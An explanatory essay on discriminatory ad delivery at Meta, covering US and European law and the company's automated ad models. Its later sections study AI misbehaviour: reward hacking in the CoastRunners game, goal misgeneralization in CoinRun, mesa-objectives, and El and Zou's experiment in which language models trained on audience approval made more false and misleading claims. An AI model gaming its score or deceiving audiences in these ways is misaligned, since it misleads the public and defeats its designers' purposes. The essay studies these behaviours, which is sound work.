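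An uneven result does not settle an indirect discrimination case, because the defendant can try to justify the practice. For housing, the usual US test comes from a 2013 rule of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which HUD (2023) reinstated after a court had blocked a 2020 replacement. It has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest.
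3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

In a housing-ad case, a renter might use a paired-ad audit for the first step. Meta could reply that ranking ads by relevance keeps users interested and advertisers' costs down. The renter could then offer Meta's own Variance Reduction System (VRS) as an alternative. In Imana and colleagues' test, VRS raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12%, so the court would have to decide whether it still served Meta's interest at that cost.

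### The government's case in 2022

The U.S. Department of Justice used both theories in the complaint that led to VRS. It objected to the targeting options Meta gave housing advertisers, the tool that built Special Ad Audiences, and ad delivery. It alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on traits the Fair Housing Act protects, including race, religion, sex, disability and family status.

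The government alleged that this was disparate treatment because Meta had deliberately classified users by those traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. It also alleged disparate impact, arguing that the algorithms affected groups differently regardless of intent. Making both claims was sensible because the government would still have had a case if the software turned out to use only proxies for those traits.

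Because Meta settled, no judge ruled on either theory. US law on ad delivery therefore still leaves open whether a company intends to discriminate when its engineers give a model sex or race as one input among thousands.

### Section 230 and the platform's own tools

An American who sues a platform also has to overcome Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a landlord posts "no children" on a listings site, a rejected family can generally sue the landlord but not the site. A site loses this protection for content it helped create or develop.

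The leading case on that exception concerned Roommates.com, which matched people looking for shared housing. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, using menus it had written, and then filtered listings by the answers. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 protected the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comment box, but not for the menus or the filtering.

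An ad platform's targeting menu is much like that questionnaire. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, said that she and a white friend had run the same housing search on Facebook and that the friend had seen more ads. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it, reasoning that Facebook was a co-developer of the content because it had selected the categories and let advertisers exclude people in them. The comparison with her friend also helped Vargas show that she had lost something, which few users can show when they never saw the ad.

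A California appeals court reached a similar conclusion that year in *Liapes v. Facebook*. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, said that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She objected to Facebook's targeting menu, lookalike audiences and delivery software, which she said used both traits to decide who saw an ad. The state law she relied on generally requires intentional discrimination. The court accepted that openly sorting people by age and sex could meet that requirement, even without ill will toward older women.

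Both decisions only let the cases continue, and neither found that Facebook had discriminated. The Ninth Circuit left *Vargas* unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. Both plaintiffs could also cite menus that listed age, sex or similar traits, most of which Meta has since withdrawn for housing, job and credit ads. A claim about ad delivery alone is less similar to the one about the Roommates.com questionnaire.

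Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims over their algorithms. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the court in New York held that using algorithms to match content with interested users is part of publishing, so Section 230 applies. The court in Virginia took much the same view of Facebook's ranking in 2025. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as its own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. None of these cases was about discrimination in advertising.

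In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta under District of Columbia law, alleging that Meta's system steers for-profit colleges' ads toward Black users and public universities' ads toward white users. The complaint is about how Meta delivered the ads, which may be lawful in themselves even if no advertiser asked for a racial skew. Delivery skew seems better understood as Meta's conduct, because if two colleges place similar ads with the same targeting and Meta shows them to different people, neither college provided the information that caused the difference. The District's human rights law also covers discriminatory effects, so the Center has an argument that does not depend on anyone's intent.

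### The US retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's main objection was that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, even if everyone had an equal opportunity. An advertising platform could raise the same objection, because an audience can be uneven for reasons the platform did not create.

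According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD decided that year to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination over disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule and leave the subject to the courts. It argued that the rule carried little weight because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of a statute, and that the rule had fallen behind the case law.

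HUD also wrote that the rule presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes varied between groups. That is hard to reconcile with HUD's summary of the rule later in the same document, where HUD acknowledges that a practice with a discriminatory effect can be lawful if the defendant has a sufficient justification.

HUD does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. Its August supplement still called the January document a proposed rule and reopened the comment period for 60 days, until about October 9 (HUD, 2026). The department had planned to move faster. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) quotes HUD telling an appeals court that it had sent a draft final rule for White House review in August 2025.

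Deleting the rule would not end disparate-impact claims over housing. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and an agency cannot overrule the Court. HUD accepts this and says its proposal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". Judges could also keep using the three-step test, since many courts had developed similar tests before HUD wrote its own.

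In practice, the claims would become harder to bring. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, expects courts in different parts of the country to apply different tests, which would make cases slower and more expensive, and lawyers less willing to represent people who cannot pay. Lehman also notes that *Inclusive Communities* requires a strong causal link between the defendant's policy and the disparity. In an ad case, Meta could argue that users' clicks and rival bids caused the skew. A paired-ad audit, if someone funds it, helps to rebut that argument.

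Lehman's concern about private lawsuits applies especially to ad delivery, because users seldom know which ads they were not shown. HUD's own secretary initiated the complaint that led to VRS. If HUD stops looking for unintended discrimination, few users will be able to detect it themselves.

HUD raises a more fundamental objection in its August supplement. It argues that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes organizations that receive federal money into "racial balancing", which means treating people differently by race to even out the results. HUD considers that unconstitutional in most circumstances. The supplement does not discuss advertising, but an opponent of VRS could adapt the argument, because VRS changes bids to bring an audience's racial make-up closer to a target.

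Meta could reasonably answer that the bidding software does not receive any user's race, and that its target is the make-up of the audience the advertiser asked to reach. But the software still relies on proxies for race, so this answer might not satisfy a judge who thinks any use of race needs an exceptional justification.

The government has gone further on credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, issued a final rule ending disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that lenders will face discrimination claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. The rule was due to take effect in July, 90 days after publication. It also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for loans,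 which the CFPB once used against a Chicago mortgage company over racist remarks in its advertising and broadcasts.

When software selects the audience, an email is unlikely to show intent, because nobody needed to write one. Critics told the CFPB that its rule would make discrimination harder to challenge as lenders rely more on AI. The bureau replied that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit claims based on effects. Courts can reject that reading, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a second lawsuit asking one to do so. For now, mortgages are a partial exception because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

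The law on job ads is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991. An agency cannot remove it by changing a rule. But Title VII applies to employers, unions and employment agencies. A woman who sued Meta over an ad for a mechanic's job would have to persuade a court that an advertising platform belongs in one of those groups. Otherwise she would have to sue the garage, even though it never asked for a male audience.

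Other departments have withdrawn similar rules for organizations they fund. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the change for transportation, ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) for schools, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) for health care. These rules do not govern Meta, but they might matter to a state agency that uses federal money to advertise a public service and finds that its ads miss one ethnic group.

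Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen attorneys general, including those of New York and California, stated in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the president and federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that states and private citizens can still enforce them. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in housing and lending. A platform's legal exposure for the same skew may come to depend heavily on where the user lives.

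### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, the main rulings have gone against Meta without requiring proof of intent. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025, after a petition from Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, has published a summary of the reasoning.

The Institute first decided that showing job ads to Facebook users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta's Irish subsidiary must not discriminate when it provides that service. Most of Global Witness's test ads had reached audiences that fitted the stereotype for the job, which raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. In European equality law, such a presumption shifts the burden of proof, so Meta had to show that its system did not discriminate or that the difference was justified. The Institute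 found that Meta had shown neither.

Shifting the burden of proof to the platform suits a dispute about ad delivery, because the platform holds most of the evidence. But a company with a fair system might lose because it would not reveal a trade secret or had never collected the right data. This is less of a worry when the company is as large as Meta and has had years of warning.

The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far its advertising algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures that neutralize them. A company can breach such a duty without intending to keep an ad from anyone.

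According to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, Meta told the hearing that its algorithm considers age, interests and location as well as gender. Bannor spoke to the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, for *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* ("Discrimination in Meta's job ad algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands"), published in October 2026. If the software gives a woman a lower score for being a woman, the petitioners might have had a case for direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify in European law. Because the Institute found indirect discrimination, it did not have to establish exactly how the software used gender.

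The petitioners' tests also found that some age groups saw certain ads more than others, but Bannor said the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor called the decision the first in Europe to hold a big technology company to account under a national equal treatment law. The decision is an important precedent to argue from, but the Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and only a Dutch court could order changes or compensation.

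On October 10, 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog for citizens' rights, similarly found that Facebook's system treats users differently according to sex when it distributes job ads, and that this is indirect discrimination. The decision is a recommendation. The watchdog cannot fine Meta or order it to change its software, but it can publicize a refusal to follow the recommendation and give its opinion to a court. Meta rejected the finding in November 2025, according to Reuters.

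According to Anadolu Ajansı, the French watchdog gave Meta three months to fix the problem. That deadline would have passed in early 2026. Anadolu reported no correction by Meta and no penalty in its October article. Bureau Clara Wichmann and its partners had also complained to the two countries' data protection authorities, which can impose fines. Two official findings have so far favored European women, but little suggests that the job ads they see have changed.

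### Ranking as control

A German court considered a related question in September 2026. Scammers had bought ads on Facebook and Instagram that impersonated the financial education brand Finanzfluss, and the brand's owners sued Meta. Meta argued that it only supplies technical infrastructure and automated tools, and that users are responsible for an ad's content, targeting and placement (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*).

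Meta relied on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that merely store material for others, as long as they do not know it is illegal. The Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this defense, holding that Meta is not a neutral host because its ad auction and feed ranking give it control over what users see.

That reasoning also undermines Facebook's argument, once made in an American court, that advertisers are "wholly responsible" for where their ads appear. If running the auction counts as control when the ad is a fraud, it should also count when the ad is for a mechanic's job. But the ruling covers only part of what a discrimination claim needs. The fake ads were unlawful whoever saw them, while a job ad is lawful and the complaint is about the pattern of who saw it. Control over delivery does not show that the pattern was unjustified. The judgment is also not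 final, and other courts may find that automatic ranking leaves a host neutral.

### Limits on sensitive data

Another European approach is to restrict the data used to target ads. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses certain sensitive data, even if the user has consented. These data include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Proving a violation does not require showing that the company intended harm or that anyone lost an opportunity. In 2025, nine organizations accused X of breaking this ban.

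Sex and age are not on the list, so a platform can obey the ban and still use gender to predict who will click on a mechanic's ad. The Dutch and French complaints therefore had to rely on equality law.

In 2022 the EU's highest court held that data can be sensitive if it reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, as a spouse's name may reveal someone's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, an interest in a gay television show might be sensitive data when a platform uses it to find gay men. It is less clear whether the data is sensitive when a model combines hundreds of ordinary signals and nobody, including the platform, has worked out which of them are proxies for ethnicity.

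The ban may even hinder a remedy. In Europe, a system that corrected racial skew as VRS does might itself be showing ads on the basis of sensitive profiling. A regulator who wanted Meta to correct ethnic skew would probably have to explain how the company could lawfully measure it. Correcting skew by sex avoids this problem because sex is not on the list.

The same act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The assessment must cover advertising systems, and it resembles the one Global Witness has called for. A company could use it to find a skew before anyone complains, if it looks for one.

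### Groups that the law does not list

Equality law protects people who share listed traits, such as sex, ethnicity, religion or disability. An ad model can group people by any trait that helps predict clicks. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, has examined what happens to people grouped by traits the law doesn't list.

Wachter's *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020) discusses people whom a platform treats as part of a protected group they do not belong to. In a mostly Roma neighborhood in Bulgaria, an electricity company had mounted its meters 6 to 7 m above the ground, apparently because it suspected that residents would tamper with them. A shopkeeper there, who was not Roma, could not read her meter either. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that she could claim ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment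 as her Roma neighbors. By the same logic, a white user who misses a housing ad because Facebook has grouped him with fans of Black music could have a claim.

Indirect discrimination law does not help people whose group has no connection to a protected one. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Wachter's examples include dog owners, "sad teens", and groups that software defines by patterns of clicks or web traffic and that have no ordinary name. Suppose a model finds that people who scroll slowly rarely apply for jobs, and so shows them fewer job ads. Slow scrollers can claim indirect discrimination if they are mostly older or disabled, but if they are a mixture of everyone, they have no claim even though they have lost the same opportunities.

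Wachter argues that this is a mistake, because one reason to protect traits such as ethnicity is that people cannot change them and should not lose opportunities because of them. A user grouped by her slow scrolling is in much the same position. She could scroll faster, but she does not know that it matters, and the model may use a different signal next week. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and proposes that the law give more weight to whether people can control the criteria used to judge them and can still pursue important goals.

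One objection to giving every statistical group the protection that women and ethnic minorities have is that every way of sorting people disadvantages some group. A garage that advertises only within 30 miles disadvantages people who live 31 miles away, and a bank that checks repayment records disadvantages people who have missed payments. Ordinary decisions like these would all need a legal defense.

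Twenty yes-or-no facts about a user define 2²⁰ possible groups, or more than a million. Even if a platform showed a job ad to users at random, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50,000 of those groups as unfairly treated. No platform could equalize an ad's audience across all of them, and trying to would leave very little relevance-based advertising. Some people would add that the traditional list of protected groups exists because of long histories of exclusion, which groups such as people who scroll slowly do not have.

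This is a strong argument against adding algorithmic groups to the list of protected traits. It is weaker against Wachter's proposal, which can distinguish the garage's use of distance from sorting people by scrolling speed. Distance has an understandable connection with the job, and anyone can find out that it matters, but neither is true of scrolling speed. Legislators could also limit any new duty to ads for jobs, housing and credit, where people who miss an ad can lose an opportunity, and leave platforms free to sort people as they like when selling products such as shoes.

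A duty limited in that way might require a platform to tell users which signals kept such ads from them, and to let users reject those signals. Nobody would have to prove intent, which would be impossible for a group that no one had thought of. But the duty would work best for signals people can understand, such as distance or interests. If a model combined several hundred clicks into a score, even an accurate explanation might include nothing the user could recognize or change.

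## Unnamed audiences and the question of emergent objectives

In 2017 an employee with enough time could have read through Facebook's list of targeting categories. By 2026 many of the audiences Meta's software assembled had no names, because a model had picked out the people likely to respond. AI safety researchers have warned that a trained system could come to pursue a goal nobody gave it, and these unnamed audiences invite comparison with that danger. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the software is doing when it sends an ad for a mechanic's job to men.

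### What the advertiser still chooses

Meta sells most of its ad automation under the name Advantage+. PPC Land's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026) traces it to April 2021, when Apple began blocking most of the identifiers that Meta had used to follow iPhone users from an ad to a purchase. Meta replaced the missing data with predictions. An advertiser now supplies an objective, a budget, a country, pictures and text, and the software selects who sees which version of the ad.

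Meta now widens an ad's audience unless the advertiser sets narrower limits, and this kind of automation has become a large business. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the company said its fully automated Advantage+ products were bringing in over $75 billion a year, up from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024. That is nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace.

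Meta has also turned some firm limits into preferences, which its software weighs against other factors. Since October 2025, its default settings have let it spend up to 5% of a budget on each placement (a part of Meta's apps where ads appear) that the advertiser has excluded. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 some advertisers found that the control for choosing placements had disappeared. They could still lower their bids for a placement by up to 90%. These changes affect where an ad appears, not who may see it.

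Software can now make the remaining choices too. In April 2026 Meta let outside AI agents create campaigns, and in October it brought agents into Ads Manager, the tool advertisers use to buy ads, according to Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* that Meta was also testing better conversational guidance. A garage owner might tell such an agent that the garage needs a mechanic and never learn that the agent had chosen clicks as the objective.

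In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize their ads in most countries. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. It promised not to use conversations about religion, health, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics, but keeping that promise depends on recognizing the topic. Someone who asks where to buy halal meat is asking about shopping, but the question is also good evidence of their likely religion.

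### People as lists of numbers

Engineers used to design many of the signals in Meta's ad models by hand. Meta (2024) reported thousands of these signals when it announced that it was moving to models that learn from the sequence of a person's actions.

The newer system has two stages, which Meta (2026) describes on its engineering blog. The first model condenses a person's history of up to thousands of clicks, views and purchases into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the person. Meta stores the embedding, and a second model combines it with the person's recent activity and the details of each candidate ad to rank the ads. The first model receives no information about any particular ad, so it may have summarized a woman's interests before the garage had a vacancy.

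Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the mechanic's ad had the list (2, 1). The software multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and shows the ad to anyone who scores more than 5. A user with the list (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6 and sees the ad, while a user with (1, 2) scores 4 and doesn't.

Now suppose that men average 2 on the first number and women average 1, while both average 2 on the second. The average man scores 6 and the average woman 4, so the ad will probably reach more men, even though neither number stands for sex. The average man and woman would both score 6 for an ad with the list (0, 3), so the gap exists only for some ads. Real embeddings are much longer, and Meta's models combine them in more complicated ways.

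Another system, Andromeda, selects the ads that reach this ranking. It cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand for each person, and according to Meta (2024) it replaced a process that relied on many hand-written rules. An ad that Andromeda drops never enters the auction. If Andromeda drops the mechanic's ad more often for women, a correction that adjusts bids, such as the Variance Reduction System (VRS), may come too late to help them. This depends on how much Andromeda takes bids into account, which Meta has not explained.

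The largest model in the system is GEM, which Meta trains on ads and people's responses to them. Meta (2025) lists age and location among GEM's inputs and says the model learns for itself which combinations of inputs matter most. Engineers then transfer what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. According to Meta (2026), GEM's embeddings alone contain trillions of adjustable numbers, and its main tasks are predicting clicks and conversions (purchases and other actions an advertiser wants).

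In 2026 Meta began to change the process again with its Generative Recommender, which uses large language models to predict the best ad for a person instead of scoring each possible ad separately. Meta has put the first such model into the stage that narrows down the ads. It has a strong commercial reason to continue, since on the July 2026 call it credited GEM and its newer models of users with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook.

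### Why reviewers cannot find these audiences

In 2017, Facebook tried to fix the problem by having people review new targeting options, which works only if there is a phrase to review. In the two-number example, the audience is everyone who scores more than 5 for one ad. Nobody stores that group or offers it for sale. The next ad divides the same users differently, and the division changes again as they click on more things and Meta retrains its models.

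Reading the numbers would not help either, because the first number in the example might reflect car videos, late-night browsing and many other habits at once. A company could instead train a small program, called a probe, to guess users' sex from their embeddings. If the probe is usually right, the embeddings contain information about sex. The ranking model might still ignore that information, so engineers would also have to remove it and see whether the ad's audience changed.

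A reviewer in 2017 could have come across the audience category "Jew hater" without looking for it. When an audience has no name, an auditor can still count who saw the ad, but somebody has to decide which groups to count. An auditor who counts only men and women will not discover that an ad misses people with disabilities.

### Four things people might mean

People could call a skewed audience "emergent" and mean any of four things, which have different causes and remedies.

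A harmful audience segment might be a side effect, where the system achieves the goal its designers set but makes something the goal doesn't mention worse. Similarly, a courier paid by the parcel may drive too fast without wanting to endanger anyone.

A harmful audience segment might be the result of an exploited goal, in which the system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for points. The boat went around in circles hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.

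An unnamed audience might be a learned category. Training often produces internal groupings that nobody labeled. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network on unlabeled stills from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats. The network had a category for cats but no objective concerning them.

Finally, an emergent objective might be a learned goal that differs from the one used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the "base objective", which training uses to score a model, from a "mesa-objective", which the model itself may come to pursue. The paper applies the second term only to models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for those that best meet some internal goal.

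Later researchers dropped the requirement of an internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game *CoinRun*, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, skillfully dodging obstacles. Although the reward was correct, the agent had learned another goal that happened to produce the same behavior during training.

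Only a learned goal is an emergent objective in the sense that should worry people about more powerful systems. The other three can do just as much harm, but they can occur without the system having any goal its designers didn't give it.

### How the advertising cases fit

The "Jew hater" category did not require machine learning, so it can't be a learned goal. It is best described as a side effect of offering as many options as possible. The gaps in Google's YouTube blocklist were probably also a side effect, in this case of rules that people wrote.

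The mechanic's ad also looks like a side effect. Global Witness chose an objective that favored clicks, and if men are more likely to click on such an ad, showing it to men is a good way to get clicks. According to PPC Land, advertisers commonly complain of a similar effect with age, in which campaigns optimized for clicks drift toward older users, who click more, whatever audience the advertiser intended. Nobody appears to have tested this in a controlled experiment, but a system optimized for clicks would behave this way.

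Advertising also has a plausible example of an exploited goal. In one test that PPC Land cites, Advantage+ caused only 17% of the conversions that Meta's reports credited to it. The rest would have happened without the ads. An advertiser wants extra sales, but a system that gets credit for every sale after an ad can do well by finding people who were about to buy anyway. A job ad could go wrong in the same way if the software found people who click on everything instead of people who want the job.

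The evidence for learned categories is better. When researchers ran ads with images invisible to people, Facebook still delivered them differently to men and women, so its software must have linked features of the images to kinds of users. VRS is further evidence. In the test by Imana and colleagues, it made audiences more racially balanced without receiving any individual's race, so the embeddings it used must carry some information about race. Since Meta used that information to reduce skew, the same category can evidently serve opposite goals.

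### The case for a learned goal

The best argument that the system has acquired its own goal is that skew persists when the advertiser chooses an objective other than clicks. In the audits of 2019 and 2021, some skew remained even when researchers chose reach as the objective, so that clicks should not have mattered. The agent in *CoinRun* likewise kept running to the right after the coin had moved.

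This could happen through GEM, which learns mainly to predict clicks and conversions. Engineers transfer the results to hundreds of other models, so a pattern that helped to win clicks might carry over to ads whose advertisers don't care about clicks.

But a simpler explanation is that the remaining skew could come from a goal that people at Meta deliberately set. Choosing reach changes what the advertiser asks for, but Meta still has its own interest in showing relevant ads.

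The structure of the auction is also evidence against a learned goal. In the formula that Imana and colleagues describe, a model estimates the action rate, and ordinary code outside the model picks the ad with the highest total value, following a goal that people wrote. A model that underestimates women's interest in garage work is making a prediction error, but that error does not mean the model has a goal.

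That argument applies to less of the system than it did in 2021. A language model that picks the best ad for a person, or an agent that plans a whole campaign, could in principle do some of the searching internally. Nothing Meta has published suggests that either has acquired a goal of its own, but outsiders have not been able to check.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Meta could test for a learned goal by changing what counts as success. Suppose 2% of men and 1.2% of women would click on the mechanic's ad, and other advertisers pay the same to reach either. A system that values all clicks equally should favor men. Meta could retrain a copy of the system to value a woman's click at twice a man's. Showing the ad to a woman would be worth 2.4 (2 × 1.2), compared with 2 for a man, so a system that pursues its assigned goal should start to favor women.

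| Explanation | Expected result when women's clicks count double | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The audience shifts toward women | Check that the original skew matched real click rates |
| Exploited goal | The audience shifts, but more clicks may not mean more suitable applicants | Score the system on suitable applicants and see whether it picks different people |
| Learned category | The audience shifts, and a probe can still tell users' sex from their embeddings | Remove that information and see whether delivery changes |
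| Learned goal | The audience stays mostly male although this lowers the system's score | Block one route to a male audience and see whether the system finds another |

More than one explanation can be true. For instance, a side effect may arise through a learned category. Only the learned-goal explanation predicts that the system would keep the audience male even when doing so lowered its score.

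For the test to work, Meta would have to let the model learn from new responses, including those of a random sample of women, because a model with out-of-date predictions would also keep favoring men for a while. The prices of reaching men and women would also have to stay equal. Otherwise the higher price of advertising to women, which Lambrecht and Tucker blamed for the skew in their science careers ad, could be mistaken for a system working against its own goal.

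Outsiders can run only a weak version of this experiment, because they can change the objective in Meta's menu but not the one Meta uses in training. The 2021 auditors ran this version by switching to the reach objective, which narrowed the gap between paired job ads but didn't close it. The remaining gap could come from competition, Meta's own interest in relevance, or something the system learned, and changing the menu objective can't separate these causes.

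### Training language models to win an audience

Meta's software increasingly helps to write ads as well as deliver them. By July 2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads, and Meta had introduced a tool that uses an ad's past performance to guide the next version. It is therefore important to know what happens to a language model that learns from an audience's reactions.

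El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

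They used 1,024 items for training in each task and another 1,024 for testing. A third language model checked the results for harmful content, such as claims that the product description did not support. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
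| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behavior. Harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and won more often, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less truthful.

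Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. After training, Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in the test set to 49. El and Zou also tested the Llama pitches on real people, and participants preferred the trained model's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). That shows the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but not that false claims were the reason.

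The researchers had told the models to be truthful, but the training rewarded only the audience's choice. The simulated audience judged the messages without seeing the original product description, so training did not penalize made-up details. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the description. Qwen's social media posts may be a case of an exploited goal, if the invented details helped them win. Its sales pitches look more like a side effect, because they became more misleading but won hardly more often.

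Neither result shows that the models learned a goal. They got better at what the training rewarded, and the experiment included no situation in which pleasing the audience and pursuing some other goal would have led to different behavior. El and Zou call the result "emergent misalignment". The phrase is reasonable for harm that nobody intended, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that the models had a goal of deceiving anyone.

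Combining automated ad creation with automated delivery could make skew worse. Suppose a tool learns that pictures of men get more clicks on job ads for mechanics. It uses such pictures more often, the delivery software detects the men in them and shows the ads to more men, and those men's clicks appear to confirm that the pictures were a good choice. An employer that picked the photograph itself could have picked a different one, but an employer using these tools might see only a report that the ad was doing well.

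### What this means for responsibility

The comparison with AI safety is partly sound. El and Zou's models and Meta's ad system were both optimized for a score that left out something people care about, so the optimization did nothing to protect it. Written rules did little to protect it either. El and Zou's instruction to be truthful did not prevent false claims, and Meta's ban on discriminatory targeting did not stop its delivery software from sending job ads mostly to one sex. In both cases, the people who set the score could have foreseen the kind of harm, though not each instance of it.

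Competition matters in both cases too. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the cost of deception, so a company has little incentive to give up sales to prevent it. Meta has made a similar argument about fairness, warning that advertisers would leave for a less careful platform. This pressure helps explain why a company chooses a harmful score, but the company still makes that choice, not the machine.

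The comparison fails where it would help a platform most. If Meta had trained its system on a well-chosen goal and the system had acquired another, Meta would have some excuse the first time this happened. Langosco and colleagues never rewarded their agent for running to the right, but Meta trained its models to predict clicks and built an auction that favors the ads most likely to get them. The better the system does the job Meta gave it, the more directly its results trace back to the people who defined that job.

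The remedies also differ. A company can often reduce a side effect by changing the score or adding a constraint, as Meta did for racial skew in US housing ads. A system with its own goal might find a way around the change, but there is no sign that Meta's system did. A platform that blamed skew on an emergent objective would therefore be claiming a much harder problem than the evidence suggests. It would also have to explain why it kept such a system running.

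AI agents may complicate the advertiser's share of responsibility. If a garage's agent sets clicks as the objective without consulting the garage, the garage has chosen little beyond the agent and the budget. If the agent is Meta's, Meta has supplied both the objective and the auction. If another company supplies the agent, that company should be able to say which objectives it picks for job ads and who sees those ads. The company could find out by running a few test campaigns before selling the agent to employers.
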